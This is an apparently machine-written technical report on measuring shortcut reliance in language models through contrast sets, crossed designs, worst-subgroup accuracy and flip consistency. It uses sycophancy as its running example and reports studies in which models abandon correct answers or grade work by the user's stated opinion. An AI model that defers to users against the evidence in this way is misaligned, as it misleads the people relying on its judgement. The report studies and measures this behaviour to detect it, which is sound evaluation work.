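# Testing language models for shortcut learning with contrast sets, worst-subgroup accuracy and flip consistency

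## Shortcuts, and how a test can separate them from ability

Researchers usually test a language model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The score matters only as a sign of some ability, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension, but a model can sometimes score well without that ability. Test questions often contain shortcuts, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training or test data but do not make it right.

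*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, the token was correlated with the diagnosis even though it was not a sign of the disease.

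Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a decision rule that a model learns and that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under other conditions. In this report, the word means the cue itself, and a model that uses the cue relies on the shortcut. It is useful to distinguish the cue from a model's reliance on it because a dataset can contain a cue that a particular model doesn't use.

### Why an ordinary test set misses the shortcut

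Researchers commonly collect one set of examples, shuffle it, train on most of it and test on the rest. The resulting test set is called in-distribution because its questions come from the same source as the training data and have the same link between shortcut and answer. Testing on new items can catch a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a cue found in both the training and test data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection in which text length was the cue, makes this point about the usual 80/20 split.

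Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem with a toy example, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so testing on more of them cannot show which rule the network has learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, performance fell to random guessing, which showed that the network had been going by position.

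### One grading task, four combinations

In the stars and moons example, the cue predicted the answer perfectly. In most real data, cues are less reliable. Suppose a model has to check arithmetic. It sees either "17 × 6 = 102", which is right, or "17 × 6 = 112", which is wrong, and must reply "correct" or "incorrect". The user adds an opinion, which the model could use as a shortcut because users are often right. Following the user's opinion when it is wrong is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy.

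| Sum shown | User's opinion | Right verdict | Verdict if the model just agrees | Does agreeing give the right verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 102 | "I think this is correct" | correct | correct | **yes** |
| 17 × 6 = 102 | "I think this is incorrect" | correct | incorrect | **no** |
| 17 × 6 = 112 | "I think this is correct" | incorrect | correct | **no** |
| 17 × 6 = 112 | "I think this is incorrect" | incorrect | incorrect | **yes** |

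Each row stands for a subgroup, meaning the test items that share one combination of shortcut value and right answer. (Researchers also form subgroups by other stated properties, such as topic.)

An in-distribution test set might have 200 sums, half of them right, from users whose opinions are right 95% of the time. The two rows in which the user is right then hold 95 items each, and the two in which the user is wrong hold 5 each. A model that only repeats the user's opinion scores 190 out of 200. A model that ignores the opinion and does the multiplication, but gets one sum in twenty wrong, scores about the same. The ten items on which the user is wrong would distinguish these models, since the first gets none of them right and the second gets nine or ten. But ten items out of 200 have little effect on the average score, and if the users were always right, the test set would contain no such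 items.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, tested a real version of this example using mathematics problems with proposed solutions. To each they added a statement that the user thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. Their test set reversed the link between opinion and correctness built into their training data. Six open-weight models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, with no fine-tuning on the task, ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only about 11% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to about 62% when the opinion was deleted, so the models had a modest ability to grade the solutions but mostly followed the opinion when it was present.

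### Contrast sets, shortcut edits and the crossed design

We can edit an item in the table in two ways. The first is to keep the opinion "I think this is correct" and change the sum from 102 to 112. The original and edited items then form a contrast set, which is a test question together with small rewrites that change the right answer but keep the shortcut. The name comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), who asked dataset makers in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* to rewrite their own test questions this way by hand. The second is to keep the sum at 102 and change the opinion from "correct" to "incorrect". This is a shortcut edit, a rewrite that changes the shortcut but keeps the right answer.

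A contrast set can detect when a model's verdict does not follow the arithmetic. A model that simply agrees with the user replies "correct" to both sums and gets one of them wrong. But a model that approves every sum, whatever the user thinks, gives the same two replies, so the failure alone does not show that the user's opinion caused it. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can expose a failure but cannot confirm an ability, because nobody can write out every relevant variation of a question.

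The shortcut edit detects whether the user's opinion influences the model's verdict. If the verdict on 102 regularly turns from "correct" to "incorrect" when only the user's statement has changed, the statement is influencing it. The edit cannot detect whether the model can multiply. The model that approves everything, including wrong answers, gives the same verdict before and after the edit and so appears consistent.

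A crossed design is a test containing every combination of shortcut value and right answer, so here it uses all four rows. It therefore contains a contrast set for each opinion and a shortcut edit for each sum. The agreeing model gets the two rows where the user is right, and the approving model gets the two where the sum is right. A model that does the multiplication gets all four.

Testing only one side of an opinion can also make a stable preference look like deference. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, presented both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as the user's own view. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it disagreed at a comparable rate when the user took the opposite side, so it had a stable preference for books. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed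 with both sides, on average 93% of the time. Matters of taste have no right answer, so testers can apply the shortcut edit to them but can't build a contrast set.

The case for crossing also applies to anything else a test varies. SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives way when a user objects, compared objections made before the model answers with objections made after, and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that among the benchmark's weaker objections, only the early ones named a particular answer. They added the missing condition, a late objection that names one. In the original comparison, the share of replies from the small model Qwen2.5-3B that matched the user's assertion was 31.4 percentage points higher with early objections than with late ones. The added condition split this difference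 into a 45.7-point rise from naming an answer and a 14.3-point fall from the early timing. With naming held fixed, the timing result reversed in three of the five model conditions they tested.

### From dataset artifacts to the user's opinion

Concern about such cues in language data grew around 2018 with work on natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). For the dataset SNLI, crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Because of the workers' writing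 habits, "nobody" and "never" were signs of contradiction, and long hypotheses tended to be neutral. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten inference datasets. Hypothesis-only models did poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a later dataset built with such concerns in mind. These results show that the cues were in the data, but not that full models used them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test items into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. A leading system of the time scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second. The drop is consistent with reliance on the cues, but the second part may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is far above chance. Deleting the easy items would not solve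 the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across labels, which is similar to a crossed design.

Two years later, Geirhos and colleagues compared these results with failures in image recognition, game playing and hiring software, and argued that they all had a common form. They recommended tests on data that differ systematically from the training set. The user's opinion became a prominent example of a shortcut after *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested five assistants of that time, all trained partly on human preferences between replies. The assistants judged an argument more favourably when the user wrote "I really like the argument" and less favourably when the user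 disliked it. The argument itself was the same, so this was effectively a shortcut edit. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. In 15,000 pairs of replies, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Preference training therefore became the main suspected cause of sycophancy, but later evidence has weakened that explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training and found sycophancy largely in place before preference training began. Preference training raised it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

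### Which behaviour "sycophancy" names

The term "sycophancy" has come to cover many behaviours. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra about systems that do whatever pleases people in the short term. The paper then follows the term through work on models that repeat a user's preferred answer, to Sharma and colleagues' contrast between matching the user's beliefs and telling the truth. Later studies added praise, emotional validation and the softening of criticism. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they differed widely over which behaviours count. The choice of behaviours can affect how a benchmark ranks models. SycEval, which tests resistance to factual objections, ranked Google's Gemini as the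 most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice and the user's self-image, ranked Gemini as the least.

Here, sycophancy mostly means sacrificing accuracy to agree with an opinion the user has stated. Ye and colleagues classify this as explicit sycophancy, which is directed at a checkable claim. It is the most studied kind, covered by 44 of the 70 papers they examined. It includes the behaviour the experts rated most clearly sycophantic, which is giving up a correct position for an incorrect one after the user pushes back.

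Even in this narrow sense, agreement is not wrong in itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels whether each user claim is valid, so that graders can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. *BASIL* (2025) raises the harder problem that a user's opinion can be valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response may be updating rationally. This hardly applies to 17 × 6, because the user's view adds no information for a model that can multiply. But when a problem is at the limit of the model's ability and the user probably knows the answer, moving towards the user's view could well make the model more accurate.

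## What averages, worst-subgroup accuracy and flip consistency measure

A crossed design gives a separate accuracy for every subgroup, so the arithmetic-grading test gives four. Published results usually combine these accuracies into one or two numbers. Models that behave very differently can get the same score under one way of combining them and very different scores under another.

### Six scores from the same answers

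A model's accuracies on the four subgroups are s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, and the subgroups' shares of the test items are w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ |
| Balanced average | (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) ÷ 4 |
| Worst-subgroup accuracy | the smallest of s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ |
| Flip consistency | contrast sets with every member right ÷ all contrast sets |
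| Flip rate | items whose answer changes after an edit that should not change it ÷ all items edited |
| Contrast gap | accuracy on the in-distribution test set − accuracy on the contrast set |

The average depends on how many items each subgroup holds, unlike the balanced average and the worst-subgroup accuracy. To compute flip consistency or the flip rate, a tester also has to record which original each edited item came from, because two models with the same accuracy on each of the four subgroups can differ in whether their errors fall in the same contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues call flip consistency "contrast consistency".

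Flip consistency measures whether a model changes its verdict when it should, such as when the sum changes, while the flip rate measures how often it does so when only something irrelevant changes, such as the user's opinion. A good model has a high flip consistency and a low flip rate, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that approves every sum scores zero on both, which is the best possible flip rate and the worst possible flip consistency.

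A low flip rate therefore means little without a measure of accuracy. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) measures agreement as the chance that two rewordings of the same input get the same label. It adds a separate performance score because a "collapsed" model, one that gives every input the same label, would get a perfect agreement score. *Are You Sure?* (2023), which challenged models on answers they had just given, has the same problem because a "stubborn" model that never changed its answer would get the best possible score on its main measure.

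### Three models that tie at 90%

Suppose Model A ignores the user's opinion and judges 90% of sums correctly, whether the user is right or wrong. Model B follows the user's opinion on 30% of the sums and judges the rest as accurately as Model A does. The user is right on 90% of the sums in the test.

When the user is right, B correctly answers all the problems on which it follows the user and 90% of the others, so its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93%. When the user is wrong, B gets every problem on which it follows the user wrong, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Its average is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, the same as A's. A model that does no arithmetic and always agrees with the user also averages 90%.

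| Model | Average | User right | User wrong | Balanced average | Worst of the four subgroups | Flip consistency | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: judges by itself | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 0% |
| B: follows the user on 30% | 90% | 93% | 63% | 78% | 63% | 56.7% | 30% |
| Always agrees | 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always contradicts | 10% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
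| Approves every sum | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The flip rates are for a change of opinion, and they assume that a model judging the same sum twice reaches the same verdict.)

Model B fails the 30% of pairs on which it follows the user, because it gives both sums the same verdict. To pass any of the other 70%, it has to judge both sums correctly. If its errors on the two sums are independent, it passes 0.7 × 0.9² = 56.7% of all pairs. Under the same assumption, Model A passes 0.9² = 81%.

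The user's opinion has no effect on A, but its score of 81% is still nine points below its average because it makes ordinary mistakes and has two chances to make one in each pair. The fair comparison for B's 56.7% is therefore A's 81%, not the 90% that both models average.

The model that always agrees with the user and the model that always contradicts the user have the same balanced average, flip consistency and flip rate. They differ in the direction of the effect, measured by accuracy when the user is right minus accuracy when the user is wrong. This difference is +100 points for the model that always agrees, −100 for the model that always contradicts, +30 for B and 0 for A.

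Worst-subgroup accuracy is also 0 for the model that approves every sum. If a tester divides the items only by whether the user is right, this model gets 50% on each side and looks as if it were guessing. Dividing them into all four rows shows that it gets 0% on wrong sums. Worst-subgroup accuracy can reveal a weakness only if the chosen subgroups separate the affected items from the rest.

### The contrast gap depends on both test sets

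Let a be a model's accuracy when the user is right and b its accuracy when the user is wrong. Let r be the share of ordinary test items on which the user is right, and r′ the same share in the contrast set. If the rewritten items are no harder than the originals, then

contrast gap = (r − r′) × (a − b).

Only the factor a − b depends on the model. For B it is 30 points, and r is 90%. In a set of complete pairs, the user is right about exactly one member of each, so r′ is 50% and the gap is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. Gardner and colleagues, however, computed contrast accuracy on the rewritten items alone. Changing the sum makes every right opinion wrong and every wrong one right, so r′ would then be 10%, B's contrast accuracy would be 66%, and its gap would double to 24 points with no change in B's behaviour. The reversed test set of Matton and colleagues likewise makes r′ equal to 1 − r.

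If the ordinary test is already balanced, r is 50% and B's gap is zero under either method. B still follows the user on 30% of problems, and its worst-subgroup accuracy is still 63%. A model can therefore have a gap of zero and still rely heavily on a shortcut, and two gaps are comparable only if they come from tests with the same mix.

The same problem arises for scores that average over right and wrong suggestions from the user. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) studies how adapting a model to a particular group's views affects sycophancy. Its net score averages the change in accuracy over three conditions, one where the user states the correct answer and two where the user is wrong. Its harmful score uses only the last two. A model can improve on the net score while getting worse on the harmful one if it becomes less responsive to correct suggestions and more responsive to incorrect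 ones. The paper reports this pattern for two of its adaptation methods.

The average also depends on the mix of items the model answers with high and low certainty. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models 240 short moral scenarios and measured how often a user's contrary opinion reversed the verdict. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, a fairly confident opinion raised the reversal rate by 25.5 percentage points on average. The rise was 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where the model's own earlier verdicts were most divided, and 17.5 points on those where all 21 of its earlier verdicts agreed. A test with more borderline scenarios would have produced a much higher average from the same model, so Huang and Zhang recommend reporting the effect and the number of items at each level of certainty.

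### Flips in the wrong direction, and flips that would have happened anyway

The flip rate is easiest to interpret when the edit changes an opinion included with the question. In many sycophancy tests, however, the model answers first and then the user objects. If the model changes its answer, it may be correcting a mistake or giving in to the user, and Huang and Zhang point out that a single flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

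Subtracting final accuracy from initial accuracy does not solve this, because corrections can offset new errors. Suppose a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, and an objection turns 10 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right. Accuracy rises by two points, although the model has given up one right answer in eight. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* found a similar pattern in three of its four base models, whose accuracy rose under every method tested while between 7% and 16% of items went from correct to incorrect. If the right answers are known, reporting the two directions separately solves the problem.

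Some flips have nothing to do with the objection. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking again can produce a different answer. Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation with the user's objection deleted and everything else the same, then subtracted:

effect of the objection = flip rate with it − flip rate without it.

Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of up to 26% in some conditions even without any objection. Anyone using the raw flip rate to measure sycophancy would have attributed all of those flips to it.

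### How much flip consistency adds to the two accuracies

When a pair keeps the user's opinion but changes the sum, the user is right about one member and wrong about the other. A model's accuracies on these two kinds of member, a and b, already limit how many pairs it can get entirely right.

If a model gets the first member right in a share a of pairs and the second right in a share b, its flip consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both right, lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. It can't exceed the smaller share because each pair counted must have both members right. It is lowest when the errors overlap as little as possible. If no pair contains two errors, a share (1 − a) + (1 − b) of pairs contains one, which leaves a + b − 1 with both members right.

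For B, with accuracies of 93% and 63%, flip consistency must lie between 56% and 63%. Its actual score of 56.7% is near the bottom of this range because following the user always gets one member of a pair right and the other wrong, so these failures never affect both members. Independent errors at the same accuracies would give 58.6%. When a + b is at least 1, the width of the range equals the error rate on the stronger side, here 7 points. So when a model does very well on one side, the two accuracies almost determine flip consistency, which then adds little information. It adds more when both accuracies are moderate, since at 60% and 60% it could be anything from 20% to 60%.

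In the results of Gardner and colleagues, models failed both the original and rewritten versions of an item slightly more often than independent errors would predict on one dataset, and less often on another. On Perspectrum, where a model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, accuracy was 90.3% on the original test and 85.7% on the rewritten items. Consistency therefore had to lie between 76.0% and 85.7%. Independent errors would give 77.4%, and the observed consistency was 78.8%. On IMDb film reviews, accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2% put the lower limit at 78.0%, and the reported consistency was 77.8%. It can fall below the limit only if the original accuracy comes from a somewhat different set of reviews. The sentiment model therefore almost never failed both versions of a review. A model that relied on wording shared by the two versions would produce this pattern, but so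 would one with a general preference for "positive" or "negative".

Over complete pairs, average accuracy equals flip consistency plus half the share of pairs with exactly one member right. B's balanced average of 78% consists of 56.7 points from pairs it got fully right and 21.3 points from pairs it got half right. The model that always agrees gets exactly one member of every pair right, so all 50 points of its average come from half-right pairs.

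### Why larger sets give lower scores

Flip consistency scores from benchmarks with different set sizes are not comparable unless testers first break the larger sets into pairs, because a set counts only if every answer in it is right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets 81% of pairs fully right, about 66% of sets of four (0.9⁴) and about 35% of sets of ten. Guessing at random between two verdicts gives 25% on pairs and about 6% on sets of four.

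How far the score falls depends on whether errors cluster. Gardner and colleagues' version of BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, has 339 rewritten questions in 70 sets, nearly five per set besides the original. The model's accuracy was 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the rewrites. If errors were independent and every set had the average size, the model would get only about 17% of the sets entirely right, but it got 59.0%. Its errors were concentrated in a minority of sets, which can't be inferred from the two accuracies alone.

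Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used large sets deliberately, to measure how reliably models do easy tasks. Their benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts. They sampled six answers to each prompt and estimated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. With c right answers out of n, the chance that k draws are all right is

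c(c − 1)…(c − k + 1) ÷ n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1).

Multiplying this probability across a family's four prompts gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of single answers right and GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. When all 16 answers had to be right, the scores were 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points.

If the sixteen tries had been independent, the scores would have been only about 23% and 70%. The real scores are much higher because repeated answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. Answers to different prompts in a family clustered much less. For another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, Kelly and colleagues calculated that independent failures across prompts would give 77.4%, and the observed figure was 80.5%. Failing one prompt therefore only weakly predicted that a model would fail closely related ones. The arithmetic of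 requiring every member to be right is the same as for contrast sets, although these families are not strictly contrast sets because a variant may or may not change the right answer.

### Measures that join accuracy and consistency

Other recent measures apply a similar requirement to rewrites that keep the right answer, and some let the tester choose how strict it is. *CAT* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2026) puts the options of each multiple-choice question into ten different orders. A question's response consistency is the share of versions the model gets right. Minimum-Consistency Accuracy, written MCA(c), is the share of questions whose response consistency is at least c. A question answered correctly in six of its ten versions counts towards MCA(0.5) but not MCA(1.0).

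Cavalin and colleagues plot MCA(c) for all values of c and summarise the curve in an index called CORE, which multiplies the area under the curve by a measure of how closely the curve resembles the flat line of a perfect model. The area equals the average accuracy over all versions, apart from a small error in the numerical approximation, because a question with a response consistency of 0.6 counts at every threshold up to 0.6 and so contributes 0.6 to the average. Any information CORE adds about consistency therefore comes from the comparison of shapes, which is harder to interpret than MCA at a stated threshold.

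*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) defines almost the same threshold score, called Bare-Minimum-Consistency Accuracy. It uses the strictest threshold to scale down the ordinary accuracy of inconsistent models. This gives a single ranking, but a reader cannot tell from the adjusted score whether a model lacks accuracy or consistency.

MCA(1.0) and flip consistency both require a model to get every version right, but within Cavalin and colleagues' sets the right answer never changes. Suppose we paraphrase each arithmetic problem ten times. The model that approves everything gets every version of every correct sum right, so its MCA(1.0) is 50%. On contrast pairs, its flip consistency is 0%. A high MCA(1.0) shows that a model's right answers survive rewording, but not whether they would change when the facts do.

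*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports accuracy on the original question, average accuracy over all its paraphrases, and the accuracy of the most frequent answer among them. This majority-vote accuracy can be higher than the average, because a question answered correctly for six of its ten paraphrases gets full credit.

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the name "consistent accuracy" for both a strict and a lenient score. The strict score applies when a model picks the better of two replies, and it requires the model to be right in both orders of presentation. For multiple-choice questions, the score is more lenient and requires only that the model's most frequent choice over all 24 orders of the four options be right. Before any extra training, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average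 accuracy of 59.6% on MT-Bench, which compares replies, but a consistent accuracy of only 22.2%. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, its consistent accuracy was 78.9%, higher than its average accuracy of 73.0%.

The half-credit rule explains the MT-Bench figure. The model chose the same reply in both orders for only 25.2% of pairs. In the other 74.8%, it changed its choice when the replies were swapped, so it was right in exactly one order and earned half credit. Those pairs supplied 37.4 of its 59.6 points.

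Whether swapping the order of two replies tests flip consistency or flip rate depends on what counts as the answer. If the answer is the better reply itself, it stays the same after the swap, so a change in the model's choice counts toward the flip rate. If the answer is the letter of the better reply, it changes from A to B, while the shortcut "pick the one shown first" still gives A. The two orders then form a contrast set, and a model that always picks A gets exactly one of them right.

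### The lowest observed score is usually too low

So far we have assumed that we know a model's true accuracy on each subgroup. In practice we estimate it from a limited number of items, and taking the minimum of several estimates introduces a bias.

If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four subgroups of 50 items, chance moves each observed score by about √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The lowest of the four scores averages about 74%, because it tends to be one that chance has pushed down. At least one subgroup scores below 80% in 88% of such tests. A report comparing this worst-subgroup accuracy with the overall average would show a gap of about six points on average, even though the model's true accuracy is the same on every subgroup. With 100 such subgroups, the lowest score averages about 65%.

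*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studies this problem in tests of whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. In simulations, all six of the summaries it examines, including the highest group score minus the lowest, exaggerated the true differences between groups. The exaggeration grew when a fixed number of people was divided into more, smaller groups. Worst-subgroup scores from two benchmarks can therefore differ simply because one divides its examples into smaller subgroups.

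Adding items to each subgroup reduces the bias most directly, but the bias shrinks only with the square root of their number. In the example with four subgroups, 200 items in each bring the expected minimum to about 77%, and roughly 1,700 in each bring it within one point of the true accuracy. Collecting more ordinary data is an inefficient way to reach these numbers when one subgroup is rare, such as items where the user is wrong. In a crossed design, the tester can write the same number of items for every row.

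Small subgroups are common when the data are fixed, as with medical records. In a diabetes dataset used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half of the subgroups shown had fewer than 25 people. That paper uses regression to estimate performance on each subgroup with information from the others. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) explains the trade-off for language models. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so adding a little bias can reduce the error if it removes enough variance. In shortcut testing, however, a method that pulls each subgroup's estimate towards those of similar subgroups may raise the estimated accuracy of the single subgroup in which the shortcut fails.

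*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) uses intervals to show the uncertainty. It calculates m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) ÷ n) for each subgroup, where m is the observed accuracy on n items, and finds the lowest upper end and the lowest lower end across subgroups. If the lowest observed accuracy is 74% on 50 items, its interval runs from about 64% to 84%, which includes the true 80%. The lowest upper end and the lowest lower end can belong to different subgroups. A subgroup with 80% on ten items has a lower end of 59%, below the 69% of a subgroup with 74% on 200 items. The smaller subgroup might be the worst, but there is stronger evidence of a weakness in the larger one.

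This formula fails for very small subgroups with extreme scores. If a model gets all five items right, m(1 − m) is zero and the interval has no width. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that tests built on this kind of variance estimate can find differences that don't exist, and proposes a Bayesian test for small samples. The Wilson interval, which Kelly and colleagues use for scores at or near 100%, also avoids the problem. For five right out of five, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

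The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test items, can give misleading intervals for the variance between groups. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 with identical true accuracy and used the standard bootstrap to put 95% intervals around that variance. In 1,000 runs, none of the intervals contained the true value, zero. Subtracting the expected sampling noise once did not help, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Subtracting both layers raised coverage to 99.7%. In their example with census income data, a classifier's true positive rate appeared to differ by race and age under the uncorrected intervals, but the corrected intervals included zero. Items in the same contrast set are also not independent. Kelly and colleagues resample whole families instead of single prompts for this reason, and the same method suits flip consistency.

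Another remedy is to use half of the items to choose the worst subgroup and the other half to measure its accuracy. In the example with four equal subgroups, this gives 80% on average, whichever subgroup is chosen. If the subgroups differ, the tester will sometimes choose the wrong one, so this estimate tends to be a little too high, while the plain minimum is too low. A tester who named the suspected shortcut in advance doesn't need to choose a subgroup this way. The accuracy on items where the user is wrong is then an ordinary estimate for a single subgroup, without the bias that comes from taking a minimum.

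## A causal model of when a gap shows reliance on a shortcut

Accuracy can fall on a contrast set because the model relied on the shortcut, or because the rewritten questions are harder. A causal diagram helps separate these explanations because it specifies what may change between the training data and the test. Matton and colleagues use a diagram that follows *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021). *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) presents a closely related theory.

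### The only link that may change

```
right answer Y ───► relevant content C ───► text X
             ┆                                   ▲
             └┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄┄ shortcut S ─────────────┘
```

Y is the right answer, here 1 if a proposed solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. C is the content relevant to the answer, such as the steps of the solution, and S is the shortcut, such as the user's opinion. The solid arrows show causal effects. Y affects C, and C and S make up the text X given to the language model. The dotted line shows a correlation between Y and S. A second example from Matton and colleagues uses biographies of attorneys and paralegals. There, a person's occupation affects the job duties in the text, and gender affects the names and pronouns.

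Training and test data may differ only in the dotted line, P(S | Y), which is how often each shortcut value occurs among right solutions and among wrong ones. For example, users may be right 95% of the time in one dataset and 5% in another. The share of right solutions, the content that goes with each answer, and the way content and shortcut combine into text must stay the same.

### The best predictor that ignores the shortcut

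A predictor's risk is its average loss. Here the loss on an item is −log of the probability the predictor assigned to the right answer, so confident mistakes have the highest loss. A predictor is shortcut-invariant if its risk is the same regardless of how the shortcut is associated with the right answer.

A predictor that always answers 50% is shortcut-invariant because its loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every item, but it can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. The useful standard is therefore the shortcut-invariant predictor with the lowest risk, f\*. In the diagram, f\* is the probability that a solution is right given its content alone, P(Y = 1 | C). Makar and colleagues show this by considering data in which the shortcut and the right answer are independent. The shortcut then carries no information about the answer, so the best predictor uses only the content. This predictor's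 risk is also the same in every permitted dataset, because content and answer are related in the same way in all of them.

Equal risk is a condition on averages. Veitch and colleagues use a stricter condition, counterfactual invariance, which requires the prediction for each item to stay the same when only the shortcut changes. A model could follow users on algebra and contradict them on geometry, and the two effects could cancel in every subgroup average. Shortcut edits would still reveal both effects because they test one item at a time.

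### How far an opinion moves the log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and −2.20 at 10%. Suppose a model has learned its training data perfectly, so that its output is the true share of right solutions among training texts with this content and this opinion s. Bayes' rule splits the odds into two factors:

P(Y=1 | C, s) ÷ P(Y=0 | C, s) = [P(Y=1 | C) ÷ P(Y=0 | C)] × [P(s | Y=1, C) ÷ P(s | Y=0, C)].

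The first factor is the odds according to f\*. The second compares how often the opinion occurs with right and with wrong solutions that have this content. In the diagram, once we know whether a solution is right, its content tells us nothing more about the opinion. C therefore drops out of the second factor, which becomes P(s | Y=1) ÷ P(s | Y=0). Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the model = log-odds of f\* + λ(s), where λ(s) = log[P(s | Y=1) ÷ P(s | Y=0)].

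The shift λ(s) is the same for every solution. It is positive if the opinion is more common with right solutions, negative if it is more common with wrong ones, and zero if it is equally common with both. Every opinion must sometimes occur with right solutions and sometimes with wrong ones. If users never called a right solution incorrect, λ for that opinion would be minus infinity, and nothing in the solution's content could outweigh it.

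In the main training data of Matton and colleagues, "I think this solution is incorrect" accompanied 95% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones. The sentence's λ is log(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.94. If a solution's content justifies 90% confidence that it is right, the sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to −0.75, a probability of about 32%.

The other two statements, "I think this solution is correct" and "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct", each accompanied 47.5% of right solutions and 2.5% of wrong ones, so both have a λ of +2.94. In these data, the user's uncertainty was as strong a sign of a right solution as the user's approval, even though uncertainty sounds neutral.

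| Belief that the solution is right, from content alone | After "incorrect" | After "correct" or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 90% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 84% | 99.9% |

Changing the opinion from "correct" to "incorrect" reverses the verdict if and only if the belief from content alone is between 5% and 95%. The flip rate therefore depends on both λ and how certain the model is about the test items. This fits the pattern Huang and Zhang found in moral scenarios.

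### What an edit measures and what a gap measures

If we give one item two different opinions, s and s′, the content is the same in both versions, so f\* cancels:

log-odds with s − log-odds with s′ = λ(s) − λ(s′).

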